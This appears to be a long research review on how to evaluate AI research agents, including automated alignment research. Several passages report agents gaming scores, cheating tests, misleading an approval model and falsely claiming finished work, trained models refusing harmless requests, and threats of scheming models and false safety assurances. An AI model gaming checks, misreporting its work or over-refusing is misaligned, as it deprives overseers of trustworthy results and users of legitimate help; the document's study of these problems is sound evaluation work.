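Drug researchers would often consider a difference of 0.1 in correlation too small to notice. Distinguishing a screen with a correlation of 0.5 from one with 0.6 takes about 760 proposals of known value for each screen, at the usual 5% significance and 80% power. Comparing agents is harder because each agent supplies only one data point. If a signal has a correlation of 0.5 with hit rates across ten agents, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.19 to 0.86, even if the evaluator knows every hit rate exactly.

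### Success on routine tasks

OpenAI reported in November, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the rate had been 23% in March, and the rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they gave to agents, so the increase may not come only from better agents.

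Success on such tasks should help predict hits, because a research project needs many steps to go right. If a project has ten steps, an agent that succeeds at each step 80% of the time completes the project 11% of the time, while one that succeeds 90% of the time completes it 35% of the time. The better agent therefore gets about three times as many chances at a hit from the same number of ideas.

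There is some direct evidence that poor execution wastes good ideas. *MLRC-BENCH* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of the gap between a simple method and the best human entry agents could close on seven research problems from machine-learning competitions. An agent using GPT-4o closed 5.4% of the gap by itself, but only 3.5% when given ideas from leading human solutions. The models tested are old, but the newer agents in Epoch AI's InnovationEval also struggled to implement an existing method.

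An average success rate can hide a low rate on a task that a project depends on. OpenAI's rates of 79% for checking training runs and 25% for serving code average 52%, but a project that needs one of each would succeed only about 20% of the time if the two outcomes are independent. An evaluator should therefore report the rate for each type of task and look at the lowest rate among those a typical project needs.

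The rates also depend on which tasks the evaluator counts. For its September figures, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Open-ended tasks are more likely to have uncertain outcomes, so the remaining tasks may be unusually straightforward. OpenAI also noted that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote. People chose the projects, so the tasks provide little evidence of whether agents would choose good ones.

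Public benchmarks may be a poor substitute for a company's own records. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that, at an 80% success rate, benchmark-based forecasts give task lengths 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's internal data. The error could also change how agents rank, because some developers probably tune their agents to benchmarks more than others do.

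Performance on routine tasks is most useful for ruling agents out. An agent that cannot run a training job is unlikely to discover a better way to train models. Among agents that can handle routine tasks, better performance may reflect better engineering rather than better ideas.

### Expert ratings of proposals

Experts can rate a proposal in minutes, long before anyone knows whether it works. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton tested how well such ratings agree. They asked ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience to score proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. For each of 45 research questions, four researchers scored three proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

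At first, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, when a colleague from the other pair had made a judgement with strong confidence, they agreed with it 68% of the time.

Agreement after discussion was 49% across all confidence levels, so discussion alone did not produce this improvement. The 68% comes from 65 of 353 comparisons, so the researchers were fairly consistent about only a minority of the proposals.

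Low agreement between researchers limits how well a single rating can predict value. If scores follow bell curves, an agreement rate of 53% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09 between two researchers' scores. If each score has a correlation of c with true value and the researchers' errors are independent, the correlation between their scores is c<sup>2</sup>, so c is about 0.3. If the researchers share some prejudices, c is lower. Averaging ten researchers' scores could raise the correlation with true value to about 0.7, but only if their errors are independent.

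These estimates are rough, and they may be too pessimistic for other uses. The same model wrote all the proposals, and the researchers compared proposals that answered the same question, so the differences in quality were probably small. Experts would presumably agree more about a mix of excellent and hopeless proposals.

The TASTE benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher clearly and confidently preferred one proposal. Other researchers' scores matched those preferences 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 matched them 60% of the time, and the other models did no better than chance. Fable 5's rate was only 48% at its lowest reasoning effort, so part of the skill seems to depend on thinking for longer. Some models changed their estimates by up to 25 percentage points when the testers swapped the order of the two proposals.

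The TASTE benchmark measures agreement with researchers' preferences and does not involve carrying out the proposals. A model with a perfect score could therefore replace an expert reviewer, but it would make the same mistakes as the expert.

Research funders have better evidence on that question, because they can follow the projects they paid for. In 2015, Danielle Li and Leila Agha studied more than 130,000 NIH grants. Grants with better review scores led to more publications, citations and patents, even after Li and Agha adjusted for the applicants' records. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 19% fewer high-impact publications. A year later, Ferric Fang and colleagues reanalysed the grants with scores in the top 20% and concluded that the scores predicted a grant's productivity poorly.

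Both conclusions can be right, because a weak relationship shows up clearly in the averages of 100,000 grants but is little help to a panel choosing between two strong applications. Both studies cover only funded grants, which hides some of the reviewers' skill. If scores and outcomes had a correlation of 0.3 across all applications, the correlation among the top fifth by score would be only about 0.15. Expert ratings are therefore probably more useful for removing bad proposals than for finding the one in 200 that leads to a hit.

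### Novelty

AI models can cheaply rate the novelty of thousands of ideas. Zhang and colleagues found a poor correlation between a model's ratings of how innovative agents' solutions were and how well those solutions performed in competitions.

This is good evidence against using such ratings to predict ordinary performance, but weaker evidence against using them to predict hits, because the agents produced none. The best agent closed an average of 9.3% of the gap to the top human entry across the seven tasks, counting only its best result from eight attempts at each. It closed 43% of the gap on a rainfall prediction task and no more than 13% on any other.

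The typical novel idea could be worse than the typical familiar one, and novel ideas could still produce most of the hits. Suppose the value of each kind of idea is lognormal, with a median of 1 unit and a σ of 1 for familiar ideas, and a median of 0.37 units and a σ of 2 for novel ones. A familiar idea then beats a novel one about two times out of three. But a novel idea has a 2.3% chance of being worth more than 20 units, compared with 0.14% for a familiar one. A study of a few dozen ideas would probably find that novelty lowers performance and miss its effect on hits.

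Human experts can misjudge AI ideas too. In a 2025 study, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas written by either experts or a language model. Each researcher received an idea at random, spent over 100 hours on it and wrote a short paper. Other experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. From proposal to finished project, scores fell much more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas, including on novelty and effectiveness. The human ideas ended up with higher scores on many measures.

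The design is strong because the same ideas received scores before and after the work. Its main lesson for evaluators is that ratings can favour one source of ideas over another. A reviewer may have learned from human proposals that fluent writing and a detailed plan usually indicate a well-considered idea, but a language model can produce both for an idea that will not work. An evaluator who compares an agent with people, or two very different agents, should therefore carry out at least a random sample of each one's ideas. However, 43 projects are too few to show which source produces more hits, and the study used a model that is now old.

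### Breadth of ideas

The breadth of an agent's set of ideas should matter for hits because an agent that repeats itself gets fewer chances to find one. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), a language model generated 4,000 ideas on each topic, but only 200 were not near-duplicates of earlier ones. Generating more ideas eventually added almost nothing new.

The larger version of Tang and Yang's study covers 219,655 ideas from five agent frameworks and five language models in 155 research areas. Each run gave an agent five published papers and instructions to propose something new. Tang and Yang turned each idea into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how far apart the ideas in each research area were. The average distance was 0.554 for the agents' ideas and 0.599 for human papers.

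Agents' ideas also stayed closer to the papers they started from, at an average distance of 0.322, compared with 0.410 for later human papers that cited those starting papers. Tang and Yang then listed the most common topics in each field the following year. The agents' ideas covered 28.5% of them, and the human papers covered 36.5%.

*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) reached a similar conclusion by giving models a reconstruction of what was known before a real paper and comparing their ideas with the paper's own. The models concentrated on combining existing work, while the human ideas were more varied in kind. The pattern held across model families and scientific fields.

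Both comparisons may be unfair to the agents, because the AI ideas were unfiltered, while the human ideas had survived months of work and become papers. People also have many unoriginal ideas that they never publish. However, selection for publication could remove unusual ideas as well as dull ones, so it is unclear how much selection affects the difference in breadth.

An agent can also easily have broad ideas without being good at research. One that proposed random experiments would have very broad ideas and almost no hits. In Tang and Yang's study, GPT-5.4 fell further short of human breadth than any of the four smaller open models, including one with only 8 billion parameters, so ranking these models by breadth would put the strongest last.

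*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Ulrich, 2026) gives another reason not to rank agents this way. Language models and people proposed products under $50 for college students, and potential customers rated how likely they would be to buy them. The AI ideas were less diverse but better on average, and seven times as likely to rank in the top 10%. Reaching the top 10% is much easier than producing a hit, though, and a customer can judge a cheap product far more easily than an expert can judge a research idea.

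Comparing breadth is therefore most informative when the agents' ideas are of similar quality. Measuring breadth also helps developers see what to fix. Ulrich found that pooling ideas from several companies' models, or giving a model different personas and constraints, raised diversity almost to the human level. Pooling looks less promising in Tang and Yang's results, where ideas from different models were on average only 0.570 apart, still closer together than human papers.

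### Progress during a run

A run that ends without a hit can still show whether the agent was searching well. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares research agents to fuzzers, which are programs that look for bugs in software by trying huge numbers of unusual inputs. Most inputs reveal no bug, so a fuzzer also records which parts of the software each input reached, known as coverage, and builds on inputs that reached new parts.

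He and colleagues set three requirements for a similar signal in research. It must take few resources to measure and be informative for every experiment, it must correlate with real progress, and it must keep doing so when an agent tries to maximise it. Coverage only partly meets these requirements. More coverage generally correlates with finding more bugs, but the fuzzer with the most coverage does not always find the most bugs.

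He et al. tried the idea on an agent that had to work out the laws of simulated physical worlds from noisy experiments. In 31 earlier runs, some agents had submitted a law that did not fit their own data, and others had tested only conditions in which the right and wrong laws gave the same results. The researchers therefore showed the agent, after each experiment, how far its current law missed the data, relative to the noise, and the range of conditions it had tried.

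In one world, the agent had to discover that there were three kinds of particle. Without the readings, it submitted a law of the wrong form, and its explanation scored 0.4, below the 0.75 needed to pass. With the readings, it noticed after four rounds that the misfit was far too large to be noise and began to test whether particles differed. Its final explanation scored 1.0, and its predictions were 90 times as accurate.

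He and colleagues present this as a single example, with one run of each kind, so luck could explain some of the difference. They also propose controlled experiments to test whether such readings predict real discoveries. Until someone runs those experiments, the readings are better for diagnosing an agent than for estimating its hit rate. An evaluator can already use them to check whether an agent notices when its theory fails.

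In *Autonomous Science Bench*, Wen and Liu (2026) measured progress on a larger scale. They gave ten combinations of model and harness three attempts at each of six campaigns in biology, chemistry and materials science. In one campaign, the agent chose four batches of 48 reaction conditions from 2,764 possibilities and received the published result for each. To pass, an agent had to find enough good designs, which Wen and Liu call discovery, and deliver a program that ranked unseen designs well, which they call learning.

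Of the 180 attempts, 51 passed. Of the 129 that failed, 29 failed only on discovery, 34 only on learning and 66 on both. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed learning in 11 of its 18 attempts and discovery in 5, while GPT-5.6 Luna passed learning in 6 and discovery in 11. These agents need different improvements, which can't be seen from their overall success rates of 11% for Sonnet and 28% for Luna.

In one attempt at a campaign to improve an enzyme, Sonnet found 195 good variants, more than the 190 required, but they belonged to only 142 distinct families, short of the 175 required. Sonnet could identify variants that would work but kept choosing similar ones, a weakness that is particularly relevant to finding hits.

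Early progress did not reliably predict the final result. By the second round, even the attempts that later failed were choosing good designs 2.0 to 7.6 times as often as random selection would, depending on the campaign. In a campaign on magnetic alloys, the five successful attempts found most of their good designs in the last two of four rounds. An evaluator who stopped the slowest attempts halfway could have lost some of the successes.

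The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, cost about $11 per attempt, so 600 attempts would cost around $6,300. At that price, it is possible to measure precisely how well an agent chooses experiments. But good designs were much more common than hits, making up 2% to 20% of the available designs, and the agents did not have to choose the research question.

### Rediscovering known results

Evaluators can test an agent more directly by hiding a known breakthrough from it and checking whether it can rediscover it. Epoch AI's InnovationEval does this with a training method, and Wen and Liu do it with laboratory measurements. Evaluators already know how valuable the result is, so they don't have to wait years to find out. They can also verify it more easily than a new discovery.

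The main danger is that the agent recalls an answer from its training data instead of finding it. Suppose an agent would find 0.5% of hidden breakthroughs on its own, and its training data included details of another 1%. Its measured rate would be about 1.5%, three times the true rate. Contamination of 1% would hardly affect a test on which agents succeed half the time, but it can determine which agent scores higher when hits are rare.

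Wen and Liu acknowledge that blocking web addresses does not remove what a model has memorised, and they plan to use unpublished experiments instead. An evaluator can also restrict the test to results published after the model's training data ends, but this leaves few breakthroughs to choose from, and the set has to be rebuilt from scratch for each new model.

Published data can also reveal answers less obviously, through how the original scientists chose what to test. In Wen and Liu's campaign on biosensors, those scientists had used a model to help choose their later variants, so counting the changes in each variant was enough to rank them well without any new measurements. Wen and Liu therefore tested agents on variants from before that selection. They also checked that programs that made no measurements failed every campaign.

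Even the question can be a hint, because someone who asks an agent to improve a particular training method with a particular kind of feedback has already made some of the choices that led to the discovery. Rediscovery therefore measures how well an agent answers good questions, and probably overestimates how often it would produce a hit if it chose its own topics.

The test can also underestimate an agent by giving it no credit for finding a different and better result. InnovationEval reduces this problem by scoring how much a method improves training, so a different method can match the original. For results without such a score, experts would have to judge whether an alternative was as good.

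A developer's own list of rediscoveries is much weaker evidence. OpenAI included independent rediscoveries of known results in its case studies of GPT-5, but said that the cases were curated and not a systematic sample. So the list has the same reporting bias as developers' announcements of new proofs.

### Tuning agents to the signal

Once developers know which signal evaluators use, they will train their agents to score better on it, and this may remove what made an agent produce hits. In the example of familiar and novel ideas, switching an agent entirely to familiar ideas would raise its median result from 0.37 to 1 unit but reduce its chance of a hit from 2.3% to 0.14%. Its developers would see better results in most comparisons and, because hits were already rare, might take a long time to notice the loss.

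This objection applies even to a signal that once predicted value well. Expert ratings may predict value among proposals whose authors were trying to do good research, but not among proposals from an agent trained to please the experts. He and colleagues include resistance to such tuning among their requirements for this reason, and they want a separate test, hidden from the agent, to decide what counts as a discovery.

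Evaluators can keep checking the signal against later hits. Suppose they record the signal for every run, and ten of the runs eventually turn out to be hits. If the signal is unrelated to hits, about one of the ten should rank in the top tenth of runs by that signal, and there is only a 1.3% chance that four or more would. If the signal has a correlation of 0.5 with value, between five and six should rank in the top tenth on average. Ten hits are therefore enough to distinguish a fairly good signal from a useless one, but often not enough to detect a weak one.

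For agent B, ten hits would take about 2,000 runs, or $600,000 at $300 per run. But if people are already running agents for their results, the check costs little beyond keeping records. Evaluators can combine hits from several similar agents, as long as they compare each hit with other runs of the same agent.

The check fails if nobody carries out the low-scoring proposals, because any hits among them go unnoticed and the signal appears better than it is. Evaluators should therefore carry out a random sample of the proposals they would otherwise reject. They should also repeat the check after each major round of tuning, since the earlier hits came from the agent as it was before tuning. The tuned version's hits may take years to recognise, so a developer would be wise to keep running the old version on some of the same problems in the meantime.

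## Judging automated alignment research

In alignment research, the three conditions for judging an agent by its best result come closest to holding when the agent looks for a training method that improves a measurable behaviour, such as how rarely a chatbot flatters its users. One good method can replace the others, a test can identify it, and the failures waste only computing time. All three conditions fail when an agent assesses whether a new model is safe to release. The assessment combines many results, reviewers cannot easily check it, and an error could lead a company to release a dangerous model.

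### Nine agents and a weak teacher

In the Anthropic study *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents a problem with a clear score. The agents had to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker model. This imitates people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. In the main task, the models judged which of two chatbot answers was better.

The score is the share of a performance gap that the agents recover:

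(student's score − weak teacher's score) / (student's score with correct labels − weak teacher's score).

If the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% with correct labels, a student that reaches 70% has recovered half of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23%. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, recovered 97% within five days. They worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

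The comparison favours the agents. The researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. Assuming eight-hour days, the two researchers worked for 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so the test was not strictly held out. In one extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds (starting values that vary by chance), kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next generation. Some of the 97% is therefore probably winner's curse. However, luck is unlikely to explain most of a 74-point difference, and the best idea also worked on new tasks in maths and coding.

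The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem, such as exploiting accidental patterns in the data or using the scoring system to learn about the answers. None of the researchers had predicted these exploits, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten in hundreds of hours of work. On the maths and coding tasks, methods that exploited accidental patterns also passed tests on data that differed from the training data. A held-out test can therefore miss a flaw if its data contain the same patterns.

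Wen and colleagues then tried one of the leading ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The idea had recovered 78% of the gap in the original task, but it improved the result by only 0.5 points here, within the noise. It uses the strong model's own preferences between answers to correct the labels, and those preferences were too weak to do so on the production data. The researchers suspect that they measured the preferences badly, since they tried only one way of measuring them.

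One failed transfer is weak evidence about the other ideas. But it shows that the best result in a small experiment may not be the best in use, so a user should transfer several ideas. If each leading idea had a 20% chance of working at production scale, independently of the others, transferring ten ideas instead of one would reduce the chance that none works from 80% to 11%.

### Ten alignment failures

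A broader Anthropic study followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents to work on ten known failures of language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The first version was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. In the latest version, the researchers dropped "reliably" and limited the claim to well-characterised failures. They also added "largely" to their claim that the methods preserve a model's general abilities.

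For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results on a leaderboard. An agent had to write up each method before testing it, and another model had to approve the code. The agent then used the method to train a small model for about 30 minutes. The agents tried between 44 and 221 methods per failure.

The researchers scored each method on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, they calculated what fraction of the gap the method closed between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. They then took the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap scores (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1)<sup>1/3</sup>, or 40%, although the ordinary average is 57%. A method scores zero if there is even one benchmark it doesn't improve.

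This makes it hard to win by exploiting a single test. In a separate experiment on prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in text it reads, the agents had only one benchmark to improve. Their best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but it closed only 2% on a second benchmark and widened the gap by 12% on a third.

Chen and colleagues report that, with the full set of benchmarks, the best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). Results were no better where there were more attempts, since the agents tried the most methods on sycophancy and the fewest on reward hacking.

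The researchers then tested the winners on a held-out benchmark for each failure. The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on all ten benchmarks. If the method had been as likely to lower each score as to raise it, this would have happened about one time in a thousand.

For further tests, the researchers picked whichever leading method had the best held-out score. Because they had now used the held-out benchmark for selection, they needed another test and chose Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and a judge model rates the worst response from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. The selected methods beat the untrained models for almost every failure. Their gains also carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

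These checks are much better evidence than the leaderboard, but even the larger models were far smaller than the ones companies release. In the experiment closest to production, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, its best attempt had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. The 65% is probably too high, because it is a Petri score and the agent had used Petri scores to choose among more than 50 attempts. It also covers only the ten failures.

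### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for at least a year. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea and covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead.

The researchers could not test or revise their ideas, while the agents' best score came from about 150 attempts per failure. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison.

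The results are stronger evidence about cost than about the quality of ideas. On deception, five agents beat the best of six human ideas in 9.7 hours, or about 49 hours of agent work, compared with up to 48 hours of human work. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model use and a researcher costs $150, so the agents' work cost roughly $200 and the humans' up to $7,200, not counting the processors that trained the models. At their core, the best human idea and the best agent method both trained the model to give the same honest answer under pressure that it gives without pressure.

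### The top of the leaderboard

Models that scored higher on the benchmarks were not always safer. For two failures, Chen and colleagues chose methods from different points on the leaderboard and ran 100 Petri audits on each. Lower audit ratings indicate safer models.

| Model | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Trained with a method near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
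| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The middling methods achieved nearly all of the improvement, so choosing the best of 150 methods gained little over choosing a typical one, at least on these two failures. Petri's scale stops at 1, so it could not have shown that one method was many times better than the rest. The methods' real value could still be heavy-tailed if it lies in how well they work on future models.

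The table also shows that a failed method can do harm. The method near the bottom for deception left the model more deceptive than no training did, even though it improved results on every benchmark and passed the check on general abilities.

The highest raw scores came from models that refused too much. In a week-long run, twelve agents trained a 32-billion-parameter model to do better on ten kinds of safety at once. The highest-scoring submission got 48 points out of 100, but its model refused harmless requests much more often than the untrained model did. The best acceptable submission got 22, and every submission that scored between the two failed the same refusal check. In a run on a 72-billion-parameter model, all 12 rejected submissions that outscored the eventual winner also refused too much.

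The researchers added the refusal check in advance because refusing is the easiest way for a model to look safe. Without the check, they would have picked an overcautious model in both runs.

Their check on general abilities was less strict. A method failed only if a test score fell by more than random variation could explain, so drops of up to about 11 to 13 points could pass. The models' ability to follow detailed instructions fell with all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The check could therefore rule out a collapse in ability but not a smaller decline.

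Chen and colleagues also checked the records of agents' work on individual methods, called trajectories, and excluded 39 of 1,601 (2.4%) for cheating. In 26, the agent was lottery-farming, as Arcadia Impact's agents had done. Other agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or tried to mislead the model that approved their plans. Only one of the 39 trajectories reached the top three on its leaderboard.

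The true rate of cheating could be higher, because an AI monitor flagged the suspicious records and the same model that powered the agents confirmed them. If the monitor missed half the cheating, the true rate would be 4.9%. Chen and colleagues note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

### Agents that settle on one idea

An agent team's best result also depends on how many different ideas it tries. Wen and colleagues found that nine agents without assigned directions soon concentrated on a few approaches, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. When each agent started with a different, loosely described direction, the team kept a wider range of ideas, improved faster and reached a higher score, but the researchers ran only one team of each kind.

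Chen and colleagues ran 21 teams on a similar question, using the failure in which models comply with disguised harmful requests. Seven teams started with no human idea, seven with one idea shared by all five agents, and seven with a different human idea for each agent. Starting with five ideas increased diversity to 1.9 bits of entropy, compared with 1.5 for a shared idea, but the advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, all the teams were at about 0.4 bits, equivalent to drawing 92% of methods from one family and 8% from another. The teams with no human idea finished highest, although the differences were within the margin of error.

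This is stronger evidence than a comparison of two teams, but it does not show that diversity is useless. The agents could abandon their assigned ideas and build on whatever led the leaderboard, so the teams did not stay diverse long enough to test whether diversity helps.

On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used the same basic kind of training, so the best of about 200 such methods is mostly the best refinement of one idea. Searching this way works well for improving a known approach but poorly for finding a rare, large result that requires a different one.

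To force more variety, Chen and colleagues repeated two runs but let agents test only methods that an AI judge rated surprising. For power seeking, the new winning method did about as well on the benchmarks as the old one and much better in the Petri audits. For sycophancy, it did better on the benchmarks but worse in the audits, where it was barely safer than the untrained model. One run per failure is too few to tell whether novelty helps, but the results show that an evaluator who looked only at the benchmarks could have picked the less safe method.

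### Research that is hard to check

All ten failures already had public benchmarks. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that some of the most important alignment work has no such benchmark. They call a task hard-to-supervise when it has no clear criteria for success and human judgement about it is systematically flawed. Spotting a bus in a photograph also lacks precise criteria, but people do it reliably, so it is easy to supervise.

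Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute examine a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps show that the next one is safe. The plan produces an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new model is not scheming, or covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal. They assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming either, but argue that honest mistakes could still make a dangerous model look safe.

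Measurement is one source of mistakes, because nobody can safely release a powerful model to see if it causes a disaster. Researchers instead use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and have to judge how far the results apply to the real model. Even in the weak-to-strong study, where the task had a clear score, a promising result disappeared at production scale.

Agents' mistakes may also be harder to find than people's. Training an agent on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents can make mistakes no human colleague would make, such as giving a test a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model. They can also produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry, and they may eventually use arguments that no person can follow.

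Other fields correct many such errors over time. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and physicists abandoned the idea after later experiments and theory. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers cannot rely on this process, because the event that exposes an error could be the release of a dangerous model.

Correct papers can together lead to a wrong conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a model is not scheming but all rely on the same assumption about how AI agents work. To calculate how much this matters, suppose that before reading the papers, we think there is a 50% chance that the model is scheming. If a study's key assumption is true, the study gives a reassuring result 80% of the time when the model is safe and 40% of the time when it is scheming. There is a 10%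 chance that the assumption is false, in which case the result is reassuring 80% of the time whether the model is safe or not.

If each of ten reassuring papers relies on a separate assumption, the probability of scheming falls to 0.25%. If all ten rely on the same assumption, it falls only to 9.2%. More papers that rely on that assumption would hardly help, because they can never bring the probability below 9.1%. An evaluator who counts papers or judges each one separately will miss this difference.

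Bowkis and colleagues argue their case without measuring how often such errors occur, but they cite evidence that current models mislead people. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. Testers caught these cases, so the figures don't measure how much misleading work gets past reviewers.

### When one false assurance outweighs many hits

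Suppose agents E and F both do safety research. A hit is worth 100 units and occurs in 1% of E's runs and 2% of F's. But 0.1% of F's runs produce a false assurance, a result that convinces reviewers a dangerous model is safe. Each false assurance does 10,000 units of harm if people act on it. Reviewers reject all other results, which are worthless but harmless.

| Measure | E | F |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 1% | 2% |
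| Best-of-100 | 63 | 87 |
| Mean value per run, if people act on every result that passes review | 1 | −8 |
| Expected value of acting on one result that passes review, out of 100 runs | 63 | −335 |

F has the better hit rate and best-of-100, but using it does enormous damage. Best-of-100 leaves out the damage because a large loss is never the best of 100 results. Even a user who acts on only one result is at risk, because reviewers cannot tell a false assurance from a hit. About one in 21 results that pass review is a false assurance, and each one cancels the value of 100 hits.

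An evaluator could easily miss the problem, since 100 runs of F have a 90% chance of containing no false assurance. F is worth using only if fewer than about 1% of the results that pass review are false. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300 passed results, all of them true. F would need about 14,000 runs to produce that many, which would cost $4.3 million at $300 per run. The evaluator would also need another way to check whether each result is true, because ordinary review can't establish this.

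It is easier to measure how often the agent makes serious errors and how often reviewers miss them. If 2% of F's runs contain a serious error and reviewers miss 5% of those errors, the rate of false assurances is 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.1%. Both factors are large enough to estimate from hundreds of cases. Bowkis and colleagues propose a suitable test in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. The estimate will be too low if natural errors are harder to find than planted ones.

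The harm from a false assurance is much harder to estimate, but an evaluator can report how large it must be to change the ranking. E and F are equally good per run if a false assurance does 1,000 units of harm, or ten times the value of a hit. If it does more harm than that, E is better. If the harms are heavy-tailed, with many small mistakes and a rare catastrophe, the average harm will be as hard to measure as the average value of hits.

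A dishonest agent could also exploit the rarity of valuable results, because withholding only its best ideas would barely change its average success rate.

### Judging the process as well as the output

If reviewers cannot fully check a result, they can also examine how the agent produced it. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* compares this to a detective hearing a detailed, consistent alibi. The detective believes the alibi partly for its content and partly because few people could invent one like it. The same alibi from a superintelligent suspect would be much weaker evidence.

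For a research agent, judging the process means studying how its behaviour carries over from work people can check to work they cannot. For example, researchers could train a model on easy physics problems and test it on harder ones whose answers they know. Success would be some evidence that it can also be trusted on problems they cannot check. Researchers can also look inside the model for signs of deception, or read the agent's logs and code. Reading the logs and code helped the AI reviewer in the tests by Luo and colleagues.

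Bowkis and colleagues reply that nobody can directly measure how well an agent does on a task that nobody can evaluate. Good behaviour on checkable tasks is therefore evidence, but not proof, of good behaviour on uncheckable ones, and this evidence weakens as the two kinds of task become less alike.

Carlsmith also proposes that agents start with checkable work, and distinguishes work that improves a number, ordinary science that experiments or mathematics can test, and conceptual research that people can judge only by thinking and arguing about it. Agents could first do a great deal of experimental alignment research, including research on better ways to evaluate conceptual work. In one experiment, physicists who do not know string theory would use AI systems to try to reproduce new results in that field. In another, researchers would plant mistakes in philosophical arguments and see which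 methods help people find them.

This order is sensible because early mistakes are easier to correct. Agents in both Anthropic studies mainly worked on improving a number, so the results support using agents for that kind of work but provide little evidence about conceptual research. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that experimental work could be enough to build AI systems that match the best human alignment researchers. But Carlsmith accepts that showing such a system is safe is partly a conceptual problem, so the problem of correlated evidence remains.

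Another reply is that other sciences face the same difficulty. It can take years to find out whether a drug works or a theory matters, and researchers trying to make AI more capable can also choose a misleading benchmark. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to learn to evaluate research without a clear score, and alignment researchers could use the same methods. Carlsmith finds this partly reassuring but notes that the methods may arrive too late. Mistakes can also be harder to correct in alignment, because a company can usually repeat a failed training run but may not get a second chance after releasing a dangerous model.

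Reviewers could also protect themselves by giving less weight to research by AI agents. In the example of the ten papers, a reviewer who counted them as one would put the probability of scheming at 35% instead of 9.2%. That reviewer is unlikely to approve a dangerous model by mistake, but wastes most of the research.

Wen and colleagues respond to a different objection, that AI models lack research taste, the ability to choose promising directions. They suggest that if taste means only choosing directions that turn out well, it is debatable whether research needs taste or just diverse approaches. An elegant idea may do worse than a simple one, and a team that tries many approaches can use the scores to choose among them. Human researchers' taste is also unreliable, as the low initial agreement in TASTE suggests.

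This argument is persuasive when tests are reliable and require few resources. The August study partly supports it, because the agents did as well without human ideas as with them. But their scores kept rising while their ideas stayed narrow. Hard-to-supervise work has no score for choosing among many different ideas, so someone still has to judge which ideas to pursue and which results to believe.

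### What an evaluation should report

An evaluation of an automated alignment researcher should report:

1. The task and the definitions of a hit and a false assurance, all fixed before the first run.
2. The number of runs, methods and scored submissions, and the total cost, including failures and checking.
3. The median result, the worst result and the expected best-of-k for the number of runs a user would make, alongside the result of doing nothing.
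4. The winner's score on a test that played no part in choosing it, after retraining with new random seeds.
5. Results for several leading methods on new datasets, larger models and, if possible, production systems, including the transfers that failed.
6. Side effects, such as lost abilities and needless refusals, and the smallest change the tests could detect.
7. A comparison with people who had the same number of attempts and the same chance to revise their ideas, or a clear account of how the conditions differed.
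8. The number of distinct ideas among the runs, and whether agents could see each other's work.
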